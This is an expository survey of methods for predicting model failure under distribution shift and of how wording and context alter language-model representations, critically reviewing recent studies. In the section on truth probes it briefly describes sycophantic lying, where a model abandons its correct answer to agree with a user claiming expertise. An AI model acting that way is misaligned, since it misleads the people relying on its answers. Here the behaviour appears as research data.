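The choice is harder for a speech recogniser than for an image classifier, because the recogniser's readout may be a large decoder, which needs far more data to retrain than a linear classifier does. Language models raise a similar problem, since post-training can leave content in place but change how the model uses it.

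In Yu and colleagues' telephone experiment, mixed training brought the WER on telephone audio down almost to the level for full-bandwidth audio, so the telephone recordings still contained nearly all the information needed to recognise the words. But mixed training changed both the encoder and the readout, so we cannot tell from the improvement which had failed. Retraining only the final classifier of the network trained on full-bandwidth speech, this time using telephone speech, would help to separate the two. A WER close to that of the network with mixed training would mean that the last hidden layer had kept the information needed to recognise the words, while little improvement would suggest that the encoder had failed.

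## Can internal measurements predict failure?

The methods for locating damage start from a failure that has already happened, and most of them need labelled examples from the new condition. An engineer who has to choose a speech encoder for a noisy factory would rather know beforehand which encoder will fail there. Predictors of failure differ in the data they need:

- *Familiar data*, which resemble the training data, are enough for some predictors. These can run before anyone knows what the shift will be.
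- *Paired examples*, such as the same recordings with and without factory noise, require someone to know the shift and reproduce it.
- *Unlabelled deployment data*, such as factory recordings without transcripts, are available only once the system is in place.

An internal measurement is worth using to predict failure only if it predicts better than something simpler. For familiar data, the simplest alternative is ordinary accuracy. Plotting many models' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on familiar ones often gives points close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how to use this line to estimate a new model's accuracy on shifted images. For unlabelled data, the simplest alternative is confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer.

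Many studies score a predictor by how well its ranking matches the true one. If dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks and there are n items without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)].

Rank correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. A predictor can rank seven noises perfectly without indicating whether the worst one raises the word error rate (WER) by one point or fifty.

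### Familiar data: how tightly a network packs its classes

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for warning signs in how a network represents the classes it knows. They trained image classifiers of several designs on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and random seed. All scored between 88% and 95% on new images of those classes. Chou and colleagues then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last layer before the output to recognise the classes of a different dataset. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the familiar classes differed widely in accuracy on the new ones.

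Their measures extend manifold capacity. The critical number N_crit is the smallest number of random directions in which a flat boundary can still separate the classes' clouds of points at least half the time. It depends on the clouds' shape:

N_crit = P D / [Ψ (1 + 1/R²)].

P is the number of classes, D is the clouds' effective dimension, and R is their effective radius. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a cloud shrinks in ways that don't make it easier to separate. With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the network needs about 11 directions. Halving D halves that number, so lower-dimensional clouds make the familiar task easier.

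On new classes, however, networks with low D and Ψ performed worse. The networks that compressed their familiar classes the most did worst, which fits the tunnel effect, where late layers lose details that new classes need. Ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with performance on new classes.

Chou and colleagues then took 20 widely used ImageNet networks for which PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. For RegNetX-16GF, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.1% to 82.7% but lowered D from 10.5 to 8.8. A new linear classifier for aircraft types was 41.8% accurate with the older weights and 28.0% accurate with the newer ones.

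They predicted a winner only if D and Ψ both favoured the same set by more than the measurement error. They list predictions for 14 pairs, each tested on nine datasets, and 92 of these 126 (73%) were right. They report that choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, apparently counting all 20 pairs.

A predictor that is wrong that often becomes useful when reversed. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). Geometry was right in seven more, all from WideResNet-50, the only network where it favoured the newer weights. Nobody could have known beforehand that the older weights would usually transfer better, so this rule is not a fair baseline. But its success shows that the 126 comparisons provide much less evidence than 126 independent ones would. Eight of the 14 pairs also belong to one family of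 networks, RegNet. On the three vision transformers, geometry was right in only 12 of 27 comparisons.

All these tests use new classes, not new conditions. Chou and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on their original ten classes with added noise, fog and other corruptions. In those tests, ordinary accuracy was the strongest predictor, although it did not always work, and the link with compression disappeared. This makes sense for a network that discards nuisance conditions. Discarding the speaker's voice helps a speech recogniser with new speakers but would make its last layer less useful for identifying speakers.

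### Familiar data and a known mechanism

Researchers who know how a model solves a task can predict its behavior on individual inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A correct solution compares the price with each limit, and earlier work had found the directions in which a model represents the results. To create the shifted prompts, they changed an irrelevant detail, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

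Their best method is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on the shifted prompt, and record its answer and the component of its representation along those directions.
2. Copy that component into the model's runs on several familiar prompts.
3. Measure how much probability these runs now give to the answer from the shifted prompt.

If the probability is high, the answer follows from the comparisons in the usual way, and the method predicts that it is correct. If the probability is low, the model probably produced its answer in some other way.

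Huang and colleagues scored predictors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On familiar prompts, methods based on known mechanisms roughly matched the model's confidence or did slightly better. On shifted prompts, they did clearly better than confidence and ordinary probes, and the patching method raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

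The method needs familiar examples with known answers, and someone must already have worked out the mechanism. It can also miss errors. If the lira sign makes the model compare the numbers wrongly but the model then uses the wrong result in the usual way, the answer will follow from the copied component and look correct.

### Paired recordings: how far the representation moves

With paired recordings, researchers can measure drift and test whether it predicts harm. Kovalev and Manocha did this for four tasks: recognising the intent of a spoken command, naming a speaker's emotion, verifying a speaker and transcribing speech. They froze eight encoders, two versions of Whisper and six self-supervised models, and trained a readout for each task on clean audio. They added white noise or one of six recorded sounds: church bells, a hand saw, sheep, insects, a ticking clock or breaking glass. They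 measured harm as the increase in errors, in percentage points. They left wav2vec 2.0 out of the drift results because its distances were so small.

When a sound ran through the whole recording, drift was a good predictor of how the seven sounds ranked by harm. The table shows rank correlations with harm, averaged over the four tasks, at three signal-to-noise ratios. The simple baseline is the share of time a sound is active, which can be computed without a network.

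| Predictor | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time the sound is active | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Drift on the task's own recordings | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Drift on other recordings | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Level at which drift exceeds repeated takes | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Level at which drift exceeds changes of delivery | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Drift was a better predictor than the simple baseline, by a larger margin in louder noise. It also predicted fairly well when measured on recordings of actors unrelated to the tasks, so an engineer might be able to rank sounds without recordings from the task. The last two rows give the noise levels at which drift reaches the lower and upper reference values from ordinary speech. The noise level for the upper value was a much better predictor. However, each correlation is uncertain because there were only seven sounds. Swapping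 three separate pairs of neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.89.

Kovalev and Manocha then placed the same sounds either only over the speech or only in the pauses. At 30 dB, nearly every sound caused more drift in the pauses for nearly every encoder. Yet sounds over the speech usually did more harm in every task except emotion recognition. At 20 dB, the sounds that are active most of the time raised the WER by 5.6 points when placed over speech and by 0.5 points when placed in pauses. Using drift to judge which placement was worse would usually have given the wrong answer, whereas assuming that noise over speech is worse would usually have given the right one.

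Sounds in the pauses caused more drift than sounds in the speech, even though the pauses were only about half as long as the speech in the recordings for the four tasks. Pauses are much quieter than speech, so the same noise changes them more. When Kovalev and Manocha measured each sound relative to the background it replaced, the gap between pauses and speech narrowed, and for the two Whisper encoders it reversed.

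Leaving the pauses out of the average would not completely remove the problem. The encoders pass information between frames, so noise in a pause also changed the representations of nearby speech. Drift over speech frames without added noise was typically 28% of the drift over all frames. This drift fell with distance from the noise, then levelled off after about 200 milliseconds.

The readout rule may also explain part of the mismatch, because the readouts use a learned mix of all layers, whereas most of the drift measurements use only the last. One comparison partly supports this. For spoken commands in white noise at 20 dB, drift was 2.4 times as large in pauses as over speech at the last layer, and 1.7 times as large in the learned mix. Measuring drift in the learned mix therefore reduced the mismatch but didn't eliminate it, since drift was still larger in pauses even though noise over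 speech did more harm.

The mismatch was weaker for emotion, where noise over speech at 20 dB did more harm than noise in pauses in only 28 of 49 combinations of sound and encoder. It also depended on loudness, as loud noise over speech sometimes caused both more drift and more harm. At 40 dB and quieter, the average harm was below one point on every task, but drift still differed clearly between noise in pauses and noise over speech. In the self-supervised encoders, some sounds in pauses caused as much drift as a repeated take even when they were 24 to 34 dB quieter than the recording's own background. A monitor that raised an alarm at that amount of drift would flag sounds that barely affect any of the tasks.

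### Paired scenes: the direction of the movement

The size of the drift doesn't capture its direction, which is what matters under the readout rule. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, proposed a measure of direction for robots. A *world action model* starts from a network that generates images or videos, called the backbone. It learns to control a robot by predicting both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. Training one took Chun and colleagues up to 38 hours on four high-end processors, so it would help to know in advance which backbone to choose.

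They took 40 clean scenes from a simulator and found the directions in which the backbone's representations of them differ. They then altered the camera angle, background, lighting or sensor noise without changing what the robot should do. If d is the change this causes in a representation, and Pd is the part of d that lies along the directions that separate clean scenes, then

q = 1 − ‖Pd‖² / ‖d‖².

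*Nuisance orthogonality* is the average of q over scenes and layers. If it is 1, changing a scene's appearance never moves its representation along the directions that distinguish clean scenes from one another.

In the earlier toy example, the clean representations of "seven" and "eleven" differ only in the first number. Noise that moves a representation by (0, 2) has q = 1. Street noise that moves it by (−2, 2) has ‖Pd‖² = 4 and ‖d‖² = 8, so q = 0.5. The policy doesn't exist yet when researchers measure q, so they can't use its readout weights. In effect, they assume that the policy will rely on the directions that separate clean scenes.

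Chun and colleagues compared nine backbones with how often the robot policies built from them succeeded on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered scenes. The table gives averages over the four kinds of change.

| Backbone | Nuisance orthogonality before policy training | Success rate after policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 0.594 | 46.5% |
| FlashMotion | 0.645 | 64.0% |
| FLUX.2 with random starting weights | 0.724 | 63.9% |
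| SANA-Video | 0.742 | 75.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 0.746 | 77.3% |
| MAGI-1 | 0.750 | 76.2% |
| Ovis-U1 | 0.772 | 72.9% |
| Kiwi-Edit | 0.786 | 77.1% |
| FLUX.2 | 0.799 | 89.0% |

The squared differences between the two rankings sum to 22, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 22)/(9 × 80), or about 0.82. The correlation within each kind of change is 0.92 for backgrounds, 0.88 for camera angles, about 0.6 for lighting, and only 0.37 for sensor noise, which is the closest of these to noise in a speech recording.

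The correlation is based on only nine backbones, and the best and worst strongly affect it. Without those two it is 0.61, which could plausibly arise by chance among seven models. The backbones are also not independent, since FlashMotion and Kiwi-Edit are adapted from Wan2.2, and FLUX.2 appears twice. Chun and colleagues took three of the nine sets of success rates from earlier papers, and the policies differ in design. All the tests use one simulated benchmark.

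They also did not compare the measure with a simple alternative, such as the size of the drift relative to the differences between clean scenes. The measure does not depend on the drift's size, so a drift that lies entirely along the directions that separate clean scenes gets the worst possible score, 0, even if it is far too small to make one scene look like another.

Chun and colleagues also looked at what policy training does to the representations. For each direction k that separates clean scenes, let vₖ be the direction and λₖ the variance of the clean scenes along it. With r such directions, the response to an alteration is

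s = (1/r) Σ (vₖ · d)² / λₖ.

A companion measure is the squared length of the rest of d divided by the total variance of the clean scenes. Chun and colleagues call a drop in these values after policy training *nuisance suppression*. At the one layer they report for each model, both values fell for every kind of alteration when FLUX.2 was trained into a policy. For Wan2.2, the drop was weaker and less consistent, and some kinds of alteration showed no drop.

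Suppression here means that the camera's effect on the representations shrinks relative to the differences between scenes, even if it grows in absolute terms. In an experiment with camera angles, training the FLUX.2 policy multiplied the variance among clean scenes by 13.4, but the two parts of the change caused by the camera by only 2.73 and 2.48. For Wan2.2, the variance grew by a factor of 4.42 and the two parts by 5.63 and 3.18. This fits the policies' success rates on altered camera angles, which were 77.6% for FLUX.2 and 16.4% for Wan2.2. But this compares only two policies, and one can measure suppression only after training the policy, which the orthogonality score was meant to make unnecessary.

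### Unlabelled data: consistency and confidence

Once a system is in use, unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful. In 2022, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a way to estimate accuracy from them by looking only at a model's outputs. They alter each image, for example by rotating it by 90 degrees or removing its colour, and compare the model's predictions for the two versions. If p and p′ are the model's confidence in its predictions for the original and altered image, the *effective invariance* of that image is

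√(p p′) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 otherwise.

If a model predicts "dog" with confidence 0.9 before an image is rotated and 0.4 afterward, its score for that image is 0.6. The model's overall score is the average over all images.

Deng and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet models on the usual test images and on shifted sets, such as sketches and paintings. They measured the linear correlation between the scores and accuracies, after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. For rotation, the correlation was above 0.915 on every test set in their main comparison. On two very hard sets, where 83 models were less than 20% accurate, the rank correlations were lower, between 0.70 and 0.86.

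Average confidence, a simpler score, tracked accuracy well on ordinary test images but not on shifted ones. Checking only whether the predicted class stayed the same across two versions of an image worked better than confidence but less well than effective invariance. A standard distance between the output probabilities for the two versions also failed on shifted images, because a model with low confidence on every image produces similar probabilities for both.

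A model can have high effective invariance and still be wrong, because the score measures only whether its predictions are consistent and confident. Suppose a bird classifier that relies on the background labels a landbird on a lake "waterbird" with confidence 0.95. The water is still there when the photograph is rotated, so the classifier may well give the same label with the same confidence, for a score of 0.95. Deng and colleagues warn that a network built to be unaffected by rotation may not follow the trend, and they did not test photographs from new geographic regions.

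More recent evidence suggests that this is a general weakness of such methods. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting accuracy from unlabelled data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. One of the simplest sets a confidence threshold on familiar data and counts how many new inputs exceed it. If a model is 90% accurate on familiar images, the threshold is set so that the model's confidence exceeds it on 90% of them. If the model's confidence exceeds it on only 70% of the new images, the predicted accuracy is 70%. Another method checks whether predictions stay the same on slightly altered copies of an input, much as effective invariance does.

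Most of the ten methods ranked models well on images with synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people. Earlier studies relied heavily on synthetic corruptions, so they probably made the methods look better than they are. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) suggests that these methods fail because they take all their evidence from the model under test, so a shift that biases the model's predictions also biases the estimate. The paper therefore adds a second, more general model as a check.

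Internal measurements share this dependence, because the representations come from the same network. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) compared how models of program code represent familiar and shifted data. Representations had generally changed more where performance fell, but the pattern varied with the kind of shift and the model. The models' outputs had also become less certain in those cases, so it is unclear how much internal measurements add to output confidence in predicting failure.

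### Warnings while a robot is working

The predictors described so far mostly estimate a model's average performance. People supervising a robot also need a warning during the task, while they can still intervene. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested whether a probe could provide one. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Across five simulated tasks, it succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with clean images and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle covering part of each image.

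One predictor was a linear probe trained to recognise the last steps before a failure from the activity of one layer, recorded at every step. Unlike the other predictors, it needs labelled failures under a shift. The simple baseline made small random changes to the camera image and measured how much the robot's chosen action varied.

In failed attempts with the black rectangle, the probe at layer 16 distinguished the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The rival scored 0.496, no better than guessing. When Mahato and Ren applied the same probe, without retraining, to images that simulated camera shake, its AUROC fell to 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures, so the probe could not be tested under that shift.

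The probe's score of 0.972 may not hold for new attempts. The training and test attempts had the same tasks, random seed and starting positions, so the probe may partly be detecting familiar situations. It may also be tracking elapsed time. When a robot failed without dropping an object, picking up the wrong one or stalling, the experiment recorded the failure at the time limit, so a probe could identify the last steps of those attempts just from how long the robot had been working. Comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only elapsed time would therefore test its value better than comparing it with the variation in actions.

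*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) shows that a predictor of AI agents' failures can score well using task difficulty alone. Earlier predictors had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94, and one given only the difficulty of each task reached the same range. The length of an attempt could also be predicted very accurately from the agents' representations. Among attempts at the same task, probes on the first five steps had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.52, so they could not predict which attempts would fail.

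A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a usable alarm. Mahato and Ren set their probe's threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean images, and the probe raised 3.32 warnings per attempt on those images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed on clean images too. But Mahato and Ren used the same attempts to set the threshold and count the warnings, so the rate on new attempts could be higher.

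An alarm can also come too late to prevent a failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) distinguishes when a score first crosses its threshold from when the robot needs help. The alarm is useful for prevention only if it comes before the robot needs help. In tests on two robot models, *SAFE* (2025), an earlier detector that also reads a model's internal features, raised alarms before human annotators saw a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested a version of the same detector in four other settings and found it late in three. On unfamiliar tasks with OpenVLA, it was late by an average of 27% of the attempt's length. The results may differ partly because the two studies used different tasks and the later one had an AI model mark when each failure began.

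These measurements miss some failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) measures how far a robot's internal features are from those in its training data, and misses failures in which the features stay close. A second detector, which checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, catches some of these. Both detectors miss other failures or catch them late, because the robot consistently carries out the wrong plan in a scene that looks familiar.

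### The predictors compared

No predictor in the table has reliably beaten simple baselines across several kinds of shift. Drift is the best-supported predictor for ranking similar disturbances, such as different noises that last a whole recording. When the inputs are corrupted but the classes are familiar, ordinary accuracy is still a good first predictor.

| Predictor | Data needed | Shift tested | Result | Known failure |
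|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | Labelled familiar data | Corrupted images; new classes | Best predictor for corruptions in Chou and colleagues' tests | Usually chose the worse weights for new classes |
| Class geometry, Chou and colleagues | Labelled familiar data | New classes | Right in 92 of 126 comparisons | Does not carry over to corrupted images |
| Known mechanism, Huang and colleagues | Labelled familiar data and the new input | Altered prompts | Average AUROC 13.84% above earlier methods | Needs a mechanism that researchers already understand |
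| Drift, Kovalev and Manocha | Paired recordings | Seven added sounds | Rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 | More drift but less harm when sounds move into pauses |
| Nuisance orthogonality, Chun and colleagues | Paired scenes | Camera, background, lighting, sensor noise | Rank correlation of 0.82 over nine backbones | Only 0.37 for sensor noise |
| Effective invariance, Deng and colleagues | Unlabelled deployment data | New image styles and collections, blur | Correlations above 0.915 for rotation in the main comparison | High scores for consistent, confident errors |
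| Ten methods including confidence, *ODP-Bench* | Unlabelled deployment data; some also need labelled familiar data | 29 image and text datasets | Good on synthetic corruptions | Generally fail on natural shifts |
| Early-warning probe, Mahato and Ren | Labelled failures under one shift | Covered and shaking camera images | AUROC of 0.972 and 0.689 | 3.32 warnings per attempt on clean images |

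## How wording and format enter a language model's representations

A language model that classifies statements as true or false should classify "Riga is in Latvia" as true even if the sentence contains a typo, has an odd word order or follows an unrelated remark. The claim is the task content, and the phrasing, format and surrounding text are nuisance conditions. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a representation for every token at every layer.

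The analogy with speech is imperfect. Adding traffic noise to a recording does not change the speaker's words, but rewording a sentence can change its meaning. Adding "not" reverses a claim, and a typo in "Latvia" may damage the only word that determines whether the claim is true. Text also has no equivalent of a clean recording, because every sentence has some style. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference from which to measure drift, and a common choice is text that resembles the training data.

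### Truth in unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether representations still separate true statements from false ones as the wording becomes less familiar. They used ten open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, and four collections of statements. One collection consists of simple factual sentences. For the other three, including the exam benchmark MMLU, they joined each question to one of its possible answers. They altered the statements in five ways:

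- one to five random character errors
- a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters
- the inverted word order of Yoda, a *Star Wars* character
- machine translation into French or Spanish
- negation, the only change that reverses the truth value.

They measured unfamiliarity by *perplexity*. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) ],

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Perplexity is only a stand-in for distance from the training data, but OLMo's training data are public, so Haller and colleagues could check it there. Versions of the statements with higher perplexity contained sequences of six tokens that were rarer in the training data, with a correlation of −0.69.

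For each altered version, they trained new probes on some of the altered statements and tested them on others, so a low score can't be explained by the probe having been trained on the original statements. The probes read the representation of the statement's last token. They also measured the model's own judgement by asking it whether the statement was correct and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers.

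With Llama 3.1 8B and the simple sentences, the probes and the model's own judgement all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original wording. Every AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The table shows the slope for a probe with hidden layers on four of the models.

| Model | Simple sentences, probe | Simple sentences, own judgement | MMLU, probe | MMLU, own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
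| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation and can't be below −1. They must have scaled the variables differently, so the slopes don't show how many points AUROC falls per typo, though slopes within a row can still be compared. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe degraded much faster than the model's own judgement, so the network probably still held information about truth that the probe on the last token could not recover.

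Gemma 3 hardly degraded. This may be real robustness, but a model that starts near chance also has little room to get worse, which is why Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes. Most of Gemma's linear probes had slopes of exactly 0.00, as they would if they had learned nothing from any version.

Haller and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's representations were no sturdier on the MMLU questions it answered correctly in their original form. The AUROC started higher on these questions than on the full set but fell at least as fast. The probe's slope was −0.67 on these questions and −0.53 on all questions, and the slope for the model's own judgement was −0.67 and −0.59. Because they selected questions by the model's answers to the original wording, the result doesn't show that it would still answer the altered questions correctly.

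Perplexity also did not reflect all of the damage. Translation barely raised it but lowered the probes' AUROC more than typos of similar perplexity did. Negation left both perplexity and the probes' scores unchanged, and made only the model's own judgements worse. The unchanged probe scores don't show that the model took the "not" into account. Every statement in that version contains a negation, so a new probe can detect whether the original fact holds and reverse its answer.

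Haller and colleagues' evidence is narrower than their conclusion that language models have shallow, brittle knowledge. They chose each probe's layer using the original statements, and the experiments on image classifiers showed that another layer may keep content the chosen one has lost. Some typos may also have removed the word that made a statement true or false.

### General and specific directions for truth

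*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wording clean and varies the kind of truth. Its statements, some new and some adapted, are true or false by definition, empirically, logically, ethically or within a work of fiction. It also includes cases of *sycophantic lying*, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In another set, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

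At layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. On the sycophantic and role-played lies, their AUROC was about 0.55, close to chance. But a single probe trained on all the sets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only in particular domains. Because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain, its success shows that a shared direction exists, but not that the probe would detect a new kind of lie.

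They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer. If w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance table of the test data, their measure is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)].

The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between their weights. The difference follows from the readout rule, because two probes can have very different weights along a direction in which the representations hardly vary and still give nearly the same scores. One of the probes was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so a probe whose scores match it must also do well. The correlation explains transfer but can't forecast it, because computing it requires labelled examples from the new domain.

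The two studies' results are compatible because the studies changed different things. A model can represent several kinds of truth along a shared direction when the text is clean, and still represent all of them less clearly when the text is full of errors. The studies differ on what a failed probe means. Haller and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of earlier truth probes to brittle representations, but the sycophancy result shows that a probe can fail on a new domain even though the information is there in linear form. This second explanation does not cover Haller and colleagues' own results, since they retrained their probes. Testing the joint probe on typos and translations would connect the two studies.

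What truth probes detect is also uncertain. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) gave 16 models statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The models could not have learned whether these statements were true, but common probes often confidently labelled them true or false. The same probes transferred poorly between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. A probe that used every token of the statement and had a third class, "neither", transferred better.

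A model also doesn't necessarily use a direction that a probe finds. When Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations along directions specific to one domain, its preference for correct over incorrect answers rose slightly, by 0.05 on a logarithmic scale. Shifting them along the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

### Irrelevant context that changes the output

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, left the target sentence unchanged and varied only the text before it. A typical sentence was "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The model had to fill the gap with "he" or "she", and nothing in the sentence reveals the mechanic's gender. They tested 360 such sentences in five settings:

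- alone
- after a sentence about the same two people, with a feminine pronoun for the customer
- after the same sentence with a masculine pronoun for the customer
- after either of two unrelated sentences without pronouns.

The customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's, but it shifted the choice in all five models, usually towards the same gender. In most of them, the customer's pronoun became more informative about the output than any other feature Kumar and colleagues measured. When given only the sentence, four models made choices that correlated with cultural stereotypes about the role. Adding the context weakened or removed nearly all of these correlations, so testing for gender bias with isolated sentences may not show how a model behaves in a longer text.

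A simple tendency to repeat the last pronoun could produce much of this. Kumar and colleagues therefore applied a stricter measure, *Contextuality-by-Default*, which tests whether the pronouns depend on each other more strongly than the context's effects on each pronoun's separate probability can explain. The 360 sentences form 180 pairs, and this stronger dependence appeared in 19% of pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, 27% for GPT-OSS 20B, 39% for Gemma 3 12B and 52% for Phi-4.

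Those shares include every pair that showed the dependence in at least one order of the two options. For GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of pairs showed it when the prompt listed the masculine pronoun first, but only 3% did when the feminine pronoun came first.

Neither pronoun is wrong, so these figures don't count mistakes as a word error rate does. Kumar and colleagues also had no human results for comparison. The customer's pronoun may not have been a nuisance during training. If people mentioned close together in ordinary text tend to share a gender, one pronoun helps somewhat to predict the next, and training would reward a model for using it. The effect would then be a case of spurious correlation rather than of an unseen condition.

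### Equal distances with unequal effects

Paraphrasing a sentence and changing its meaning both move its representation. Tanvir and Zhong (2026) compared the two movements in *Fisher-IRG*. They wrote ten paraphrases and 64 versions with a changed meaning for each of 1,800 sentences. For a sentence about a city council approving a new library, one paraphrase used the passive voice, and one version with a changed meaning had the council reject the library.

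At each layer, they looked for a paraphrase and a change of meaning that moved the representation by almost the same Euclidean distance, within 10%. They then measured how much each movement changed the model's probabilities for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small movement δ away from a representation h, this divergence is approximately

½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σ_y p(y | h) g_y g_yᵀ.

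Here p(y | h) is the probability of token y, and g_y is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to h. The Fisher information matrix F extends the readout rule to a nonlinear readout with many outputs. Suppose F has diagonal entries of 4 for the first number in a representation and 0.04 for the second, and all its other entries are 0. Moving the first number by 0.1 changes the output by ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02 nats, while moving the second by the same amount changes it by 0.0002 nats.

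The change of meaning had at least twice the effect of the equally distant paraphrase in 24.1% of matched cases for Mistral, 17.1% for Gemma, 12.6% for Qwen2.5 and 5.8% for Llama 3. The share varied strongly with depth. In Mistral, which has 32 layers, it peaked at 52% in layer 17 and was below 6% from layer 24 to layer 31. Llama 3 had no such cases between layers 21 and 29. Distance is therefore a poorer guide to effect at some depths than at others. Tanvir and Zhong did not count cases where the paraphrase had the larger effect, so unequal effects may be more common than these shares suggest. The next token after a complete sentence is also only a rough indicator of how the model has interpreted the sentence.

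Tanvir and Zhong then used F to find 16 directions at layer 10 along which the output responds more to changes of meaning than to paraphrases. They replaced a sentence's components along these directions with those of another sentence. Across seven language models, this changed the output by an average of 0.003 nats when the other sentence was a paraphrase and 3.79 nats when it had a different meaning. Replacing all the components except those 16 with those of the sentence with a different meaning changed the output by 2.04 nats. The 16 directions thus have more effect than the thousands of others combined, but much of the meaning still lies outside them.

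They also searched for such directions using only how far the representations move, ignoring the output. The average alignment between the two sets of directions was 0.06 to 0.07 (1 means they coincide), compared with about 0.05 for two random sets of 16 directions in 4,096 dimensions. This is a reason for caution about predictors such as nuisance orthogonality, which are based on the assumption that the readout relies on the directions in which representations vary most.

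### Information that post-training leaves misread

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant, usually starting with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested what post-training changes, using six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions.

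The main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Laubrock scored both the probes and the models' answers with

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC),

where z converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives 0, and a d′ of 1.35 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83. A negative value means that the scores put the texts in the wrong order.

Linear probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. On the answers, d′ was mostly near zero or negative, and post-training lowered it in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across all 18. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the information was available in ordinary vocabulary and style.

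To find where the change happened, Laubrock copied representations between the base and fine-tuned versions of the same model as they read the same textbook summary. In Apertus 1.5 8B, d′ was 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 after fine-tuning. Replacing the base model's representations of the text at layer 16 of 32 with the fine-tuned model's left d′ at 0.43. Replacing its representations of the question and answer cue, which follow the text, lowered d′ to −0.42. OLMo 2 7B showed the same pattern at that layer. So by the middle of the network, fine-tuning had changed how the model uses the text when processing the question, not how it represents the text. In lower layers, the text representations carried part of the change in Apertus but not in OLMo 2.

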